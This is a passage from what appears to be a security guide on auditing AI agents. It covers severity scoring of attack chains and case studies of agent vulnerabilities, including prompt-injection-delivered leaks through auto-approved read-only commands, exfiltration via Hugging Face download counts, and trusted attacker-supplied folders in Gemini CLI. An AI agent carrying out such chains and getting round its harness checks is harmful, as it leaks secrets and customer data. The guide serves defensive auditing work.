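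Recording tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a program that checks each tool call and writes a signed, linked record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that AGATE can replay 5,033 stored events in 0.24 seconds, but they didn't measure its effect on a running agent.

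Reading the logs usually takes more work. The support desk sends 200 replies a day, or 18,000 emails in ninety days. The auditor can search all of them automatically for secrets and for records that don't belong to the recipient, then read a random sample for violations the search missed. If 300 randomly chosen emails contain no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 180 emails with violations.

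## Rating the findings and checking the fixes

Security teams usually decide which findings to fix first by sorting them by severity score. This works badly for attack chains because each score covers only one flaw. On the support agent's list, the `run_report` bug could appear as a minor flaw in an internal tool. The permission to email ticket authors wouldn't appear at all, since the support desk depends on it. Together they can lead the agent to email the payment key to a stranger, so the auditor has to rate the chain as well as its parts.

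### Scoring the file bug

The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical. In version 3.1, this is the formula for a flaw that harms only the system containing it:

**score = 6.42 × impact + 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction**

Each word stands for a number that CVSS assigns to one of the auditor's answers, and the auditor rounds the result up to one decimal place. `run_report` exposes secrets but can't change or delete anything, so its impact is 0.56. An attacker can use it over a network (0.85) without another person's help (0.85). The other two numbers depend on who the attacker is and how the auditor treats the model.

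| Case | Complexity | Privileges | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted employees can use the tool | Low (0.77) | High (0.27) | 3.60 + 1.23 | 4.9 |
| Anyone who opens a ticket can reach it | Low (0.77) | None (0.85) | 3.60 + 3.89 | 7.5 |
| The same, but the model may not comply | High (0.44) | None (0.85) | 3.60 + 2.22 | 5.9 |

Connecting the tool to the agent raised the score from 4.9 to 7.5, so any score that predates such a connection needs recalculating.

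A score of 7.5 seems better than 5.9 here because an attacker can keep opening tickets with almost no effort. This is debatable, since CVSS treats complexity as high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the model's choice is arguably one of them. The auditor should explain the chosen score and put the measured success rate next to it.

These scores exclude what an outsider could do with the payment key. If the key allows payments, the harm reaches a second system and includes unauthorised changes. Counting both effects makes the score 10.0. The CVSS guide allows a combined score for a chain, and the auditor should report it separately from the score for the bug.

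### What the scale can't express

CVSS 3.1 has only two levels of attack complexity, so an attack that works once in a hundred attempts can get the same score as one that works half the time. It has no way to record that a planted note affects other customers months later. It also rates vulnerabilities, so it doesn't cover cases where the support agent emails one customer's record to another and no bug is involved. For a chain like that, the auditor can describe the violation, the attacker's starting position and the success rate, and let the company rank it by harm.

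OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. This version starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, then applies ten amplification factors, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The amplification factors include how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, so the same bug can score higher in a more powerful agent.

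The extra arithmetic can make a score look more exact than it is. OWASP includes a caveat about ordinal scales, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. For example, "full autonomy" is more than "some autonomy", but nobody can say it is twice as much. An auditor who uses the mitigation factor to give credit for an approval prompt that nobody reads will also lower the score of a chain that still works. For now, it makes sense to report an ordinary CVSS score, which other teams can compare, and explain in words what the agent adds.

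### Paperclip: an ordinary bug in front of agents' credentials

Paperclip is an open-source platform for running teams of AI agents. It assigns them work, manages their credentials and can let them run commands on the server. In April 2026, its developers disclosed CVE-2026-41679, a vulnerability with a severity score of 10.0. In *Breaking the Paperclip*, Layani (2026) explains how the Oasis Security researchers who found it got from an open sign-up page to the server.

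| Step | What crossed which boundary | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | A stranger became a registered user | Did anyone invite this person or confirm the email address? |
| Credential | The new user gained management access | Did somebody else approve the request? |
| Import | The user's configuration file created a company and its agents | Is this user an administrator, as direct creation requires? |
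| Run | A command in that file ran on the server | None beyond those above, since agents are meant to run commands |

Open sign-up is a normal setting on many websites, and importing a configuration is a legitimate feature. Few people would worry about either if it were rated alone, but the 10.0 score is for the whole chain.

The attack exploits an ordinary authorisation bug and doesn't involve prompt injection. The import route had a weaker check than the direct route to the same result. The bug is more serious here than it would be in a photo gallery because of the access an attacker could gain. Layani told SC Media that someone who takes over an agent platform may reach far more than the application itself, because these platforms often hold credentials for other systems. That extra risk can't raise the score, since 10.0 is already the maximum, so the score would be the same for a test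 server with no credentials and a live one connected to a company's bank account.

The score also stayed the same while the danger grew. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, CISA recorded a proof of concept on 23 April. On 17 August, the EU's network of incident response teams listed the flaw as exploited, with 75% confidence. That listing would have given a company that had postponed the update in April good reason to reconsider.

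Oasis found two more flaws in Paperclip, with scores of 9.6 and 8.3. The lower-scored flaw exposed deployment details and agents' documentation through requests that lacked a login or authorisation check. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media that it was worth patching but "not in the same class as the other two". Layani points out that the exposed details make other attacks easier. Both can be right, because a small leak matters more if an attacker can use it for the next step of a chain.

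In the same release, the developers fixed another flaw that an attacker could exploit from inside the platform. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41208* describes how someone who controlled one agent's credential could make the server run commands. If the developers had fixed only the import route, an attacker who hijacked an agent could still have taken control of the server.

### Novee: approved steps that combined into a leak

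Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in automated workflows, which start when someone files a bug report or proposes a code change and often run unwatched. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged used each vendor's own repository and default configuration, so the vendors couldn't attribute the findings to a user's careless setup.

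In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and places the flaws in the harness. The harness might approve a command because the command only reads data, and a later step might publish the output by default. Neither decision looks wrong by itself, but together they publish a secret.

Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's workflow, the second and third after the company had patched the one before. The first got past the checks on shell commands. After Anthropic removed shell access, he got secrets out through commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read data. The third flaw, described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), was that Claude Code had approved requests to all of Hugging Face's website in advance, although anyone can publish files there. Requests for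 an attacker's files changed their public download counts, and the attacker could read stolen data from those changes.

Three published scores for this flaw differ widely:

| Source | CVSS version | Does a user have to take part? | Can the attacker change data? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE (official record) | 4.0 | Passively | No | 6.0 |
| GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) | 3.1 | Yes | No | 6.5 |
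| WatchStack's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) | 3.1 | No | Yes | 9.1 |

GitLab and WatchStack use the same version of CVSS, so the auditor can trace the 2.6-point difference between their scores. Changing only the user interaction metric, from required to none, raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5. That change is reasonable for an unattended workflow, but less so when a developer is at the keyboard. The other 1.6 points come from the claim that the attacker can change data, which is hard to justify because the published description mentions only data leaks. For an unattended workflow, 7.5 is probably the fairest score, though none of the three sources gives it.

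According to Anthropic's advisory, reliable exploitation required a way to get untrusted content into the agent's context. The company thanked Novee and fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, which users with automatic updates received automatically. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 23 June. Meged says Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy" and that each closed the specific hole. He criticizes the bounty system because it pays for one bypass at a time, which encourages everyone to consider the problem solved. He also says he learned from each patch where to look next.

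Google's advisory covers two problems in Gemini CLI, its coding agent, and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the agent trusted the folder it was working in when it ran unattended, even if a stranger had supplied the files. In a mode that approves tool calls automatically, it also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands. The advisory gives the maximum severity score of 10.0, although it limits the impact to unattended workflows. Google changed the trust rule so that the agent loads settings only from folders that have been explicitly trusted.

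In OpenAI's case, two stages of a workflow shared a workspace, and the later stage had more power. An attacker who got the earlier stage to write text could therefore pass that text to the later stage as trusted instructions. Witts reports that OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and that the vendors have patched all the flaws.

The vendors' advisories are good evidence for the individual flaws in the Anthropic and Google products. Meged's broader claim, that agent developers across the industry share a mistaken assumption about trust, is based on three products. Novee also builds automated penetration testing, so it benefits when companies worry about such flaws. The claim is still plausible because Paperclip and the OpenClaw gateway failed in a similar way.

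### When a vendor calls it intended behaviour

Intruder lists a Claude Code flaw that could let someone insert commands through the agent's authentication settings, with a score of 9.3 and the tag "disputed". It also tags as disputed another flaw that depends on a setting in the user's own environment.

As in the Aider case, the deployment matters. On a developer's laptop, anyone who can change such settings can usually run commands already, which may be why the entries are disputed. In an automated workflow, the settings might come from a stranger's proposed code change.

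A vendor's position can also change. Until version 0.39.1, trusting the working folder was simply how Gemini CLI behaved in unattended workflows.

An auditor can report a finding without the vendor's agreement or a CVE number. A finding is valid if the attack let the attacker do something in this company's deployment that they couldn't already do. If the vendor won't change the product, the company still has to decide whether to restrict it, isolate it or stop using it. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, suggests asking vendors before signing a contract whether they publish a list of what they don't count as a vulnerability.

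### Choosing a fix

Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* assumes, as David C does, that an injection will succeed, so the remaining defenses are to restrict who can supply the input and to limit the damage a successful attack can do. The support desk has to accept input from strangers, so most of its options limit the damage.

| Fix | In the support agent | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
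|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | `run_report` rejects files outside its folder | Anyone using this tool to read other files | Leaks of customer records, and other routes to the key | A few lines of code and a test |
| Remove the permission | The tool's account can't read the key file | Leaks of the key through any tool that uses this account | Other files the account can read | Little, unless a forgotten job needs the permission |
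| Separate the context | A run with no tools reads the ticket, and passes a second run only a choice from a fixed list | Most planted instructions, including those aimed at bugs nobody has found | A wrong choice from the list | A redesign, and worse answers to unusual tickets |
| Add an approval | An employee reads each email before it goes | Leaks the employee notices | Leaks the employee misses | At a minute each, 200 emails take more than three hours a day |

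To stop the key from leaking, the company should fix the bug and remove the permission, because both take little work and each would still protect the key if the other were done wrong. Neither protects customer records, so the company also needs the harness to restrict `search_customers` to the logged-in customer. Approvals make more sense for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as large refunds, since an employee can check two of those a day properly.

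Meged recommends checking trust again when a later component uses the data. For the support agent, that would mean checking each email's data against its recipient just before `send_email` runs.

If a proper fix will take weeks, the company can disconnect `run_report` in the meantime. It should also replace the payment key unless it can rule out a leak from the logs, because fixing the tool won't stop someone who has already copied the key from using it.

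### Testing the fix

The auditor should first check which version is running. Paperclip's official record lists versions before 2026.410.0 as affected, but the description in the same record gives 2026.416.0 as the version with the fix. A scanner that relied on the list could mark a vulnerable server as safe. Google's workflow add-on normally downloads the latest version of Gemini CLI, but a workflow that specifies an older version will keep using it.

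Installing the right version may not be enough. After the update, Google asks operators to set a variable that marks the folder as trusted, and to harden the workflow first if it handles untrusted input. If an operator sets the variable but skips the hardening, the patched agent trusts strangers' files again.

The retest for the support agent then has three parts.

The auditor repeats the original attack chain on the old version, to confirm that the test still works, and then on the new one. If the chain leaked the key in only 3% of runs before the fix, a few runs without a leak are weak evidence that the fix works. The auditor should therefore also repeat the direct `run_report` call without the model, which the new path check should refuse every time.

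**Variants.** A fix may block only the example in the audit report, so the auditor should vary one part of the chain at a time:

- the form of the input, such as a link inside the reports folder that leads outside it
- the tool, in case another one runs under an account that can read the key
- the source, such as a customer record or a saved note in place of a ticket
- the exit, such as `fetch_url` in place of `send_email`
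- the mode, such as a scheduled run with no employee present

The workflow Meged tested shows why this is worth the time. Microsoft (2026) separately found that the workflow could expose secrets when it processed untrusted material from GitHub. GMO Flatt Security found that one of the workflow's modes checked that a human had triggered the run, but another did not.

**Harmless tasks.** The auditor runs the same ordinary tickets before and after the fix and compares the answers, because security fixes often break legitimate work, sometimes without an error message. Google warned that some workflows "may fail silently" once the agent enforced the list of permitted commands. A support agent that can no longer open export reports might still send polite but useless replies, and staff under pressure could respond by restoring the permission the fix removed.

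### When to audit again

Most changes call for repeating only part of the audit.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | Live tests and success rates. The list of what the tools can do still holds |
| A new tool, or a change to an existing one | The code review, the context map and the check of tool combinations |
| Wider scopes, a new account or a new standing approval | The permission review, and any chain that uses the new power |
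| New people can write to something the agent reads | The context map, and live tests from their starting position |
| More users or agents share a memory | The marker tests |
| The agent begins to call another agent | The delegation review, and tests that cross both agents |
| A harness update or a new mode | Tests of every guardrail in every mode |
| An incident, or an advisory for a component | The chain concerned and its variants |

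Suppliers can make some of these changes without notice, so the company should pin the versions of its models and tools where it can and regularly compare the running system with the dated inventory. A change that affects several rows, such as opening an internal agent to the public, probably justifies a full audit.

### Judging an audit report

Automated tools now write some audit reports, and the tools' severity ratings need the same scrutiny as a person's. OpenAI claims that in the research preview of its automated auditor, Codex Security, it cut findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% and false positives by more than half. Both figures are reductions from an earlier version, so a buyer can't tell from them how many of the remaining findings are wrong.

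Whoever or whatever wrote the report, the reader can ask:

| Question | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| Which system did the auditors test, and on what date? | The report names the product but not the versions, settings and tools |
| What could they see? | They tested from outside, but the report makes claims about the code |
| Where did each attacker start? | A finding calls someone an outsider who already had a login |
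| Did anyone observe the violation in the running agent? | The report mixes candidate and validated findings |
| Would it have happened without the planted content? | There was no control run |
| Which guardrails were on? | The testers switched off approvals to save time |
| How many attempts did they make, and did they adapt? | The report gives a percentage without the number of runs |
| Did they rate whole chains? | Every finding concerns a single component |
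| Why does each finding have its score? | The report gives the number but not the answers behind it |
| Who retested the fixes, and with which variants? | A developer marked the finding as closed |
| Can the agent still do its job? | Nobody tried ordinary tasks after the fixes |
| What did the auditors leave out? | The report lists no exclusions |
| Do the auditors sell the remedy they recommend? | The report considers no other fix |
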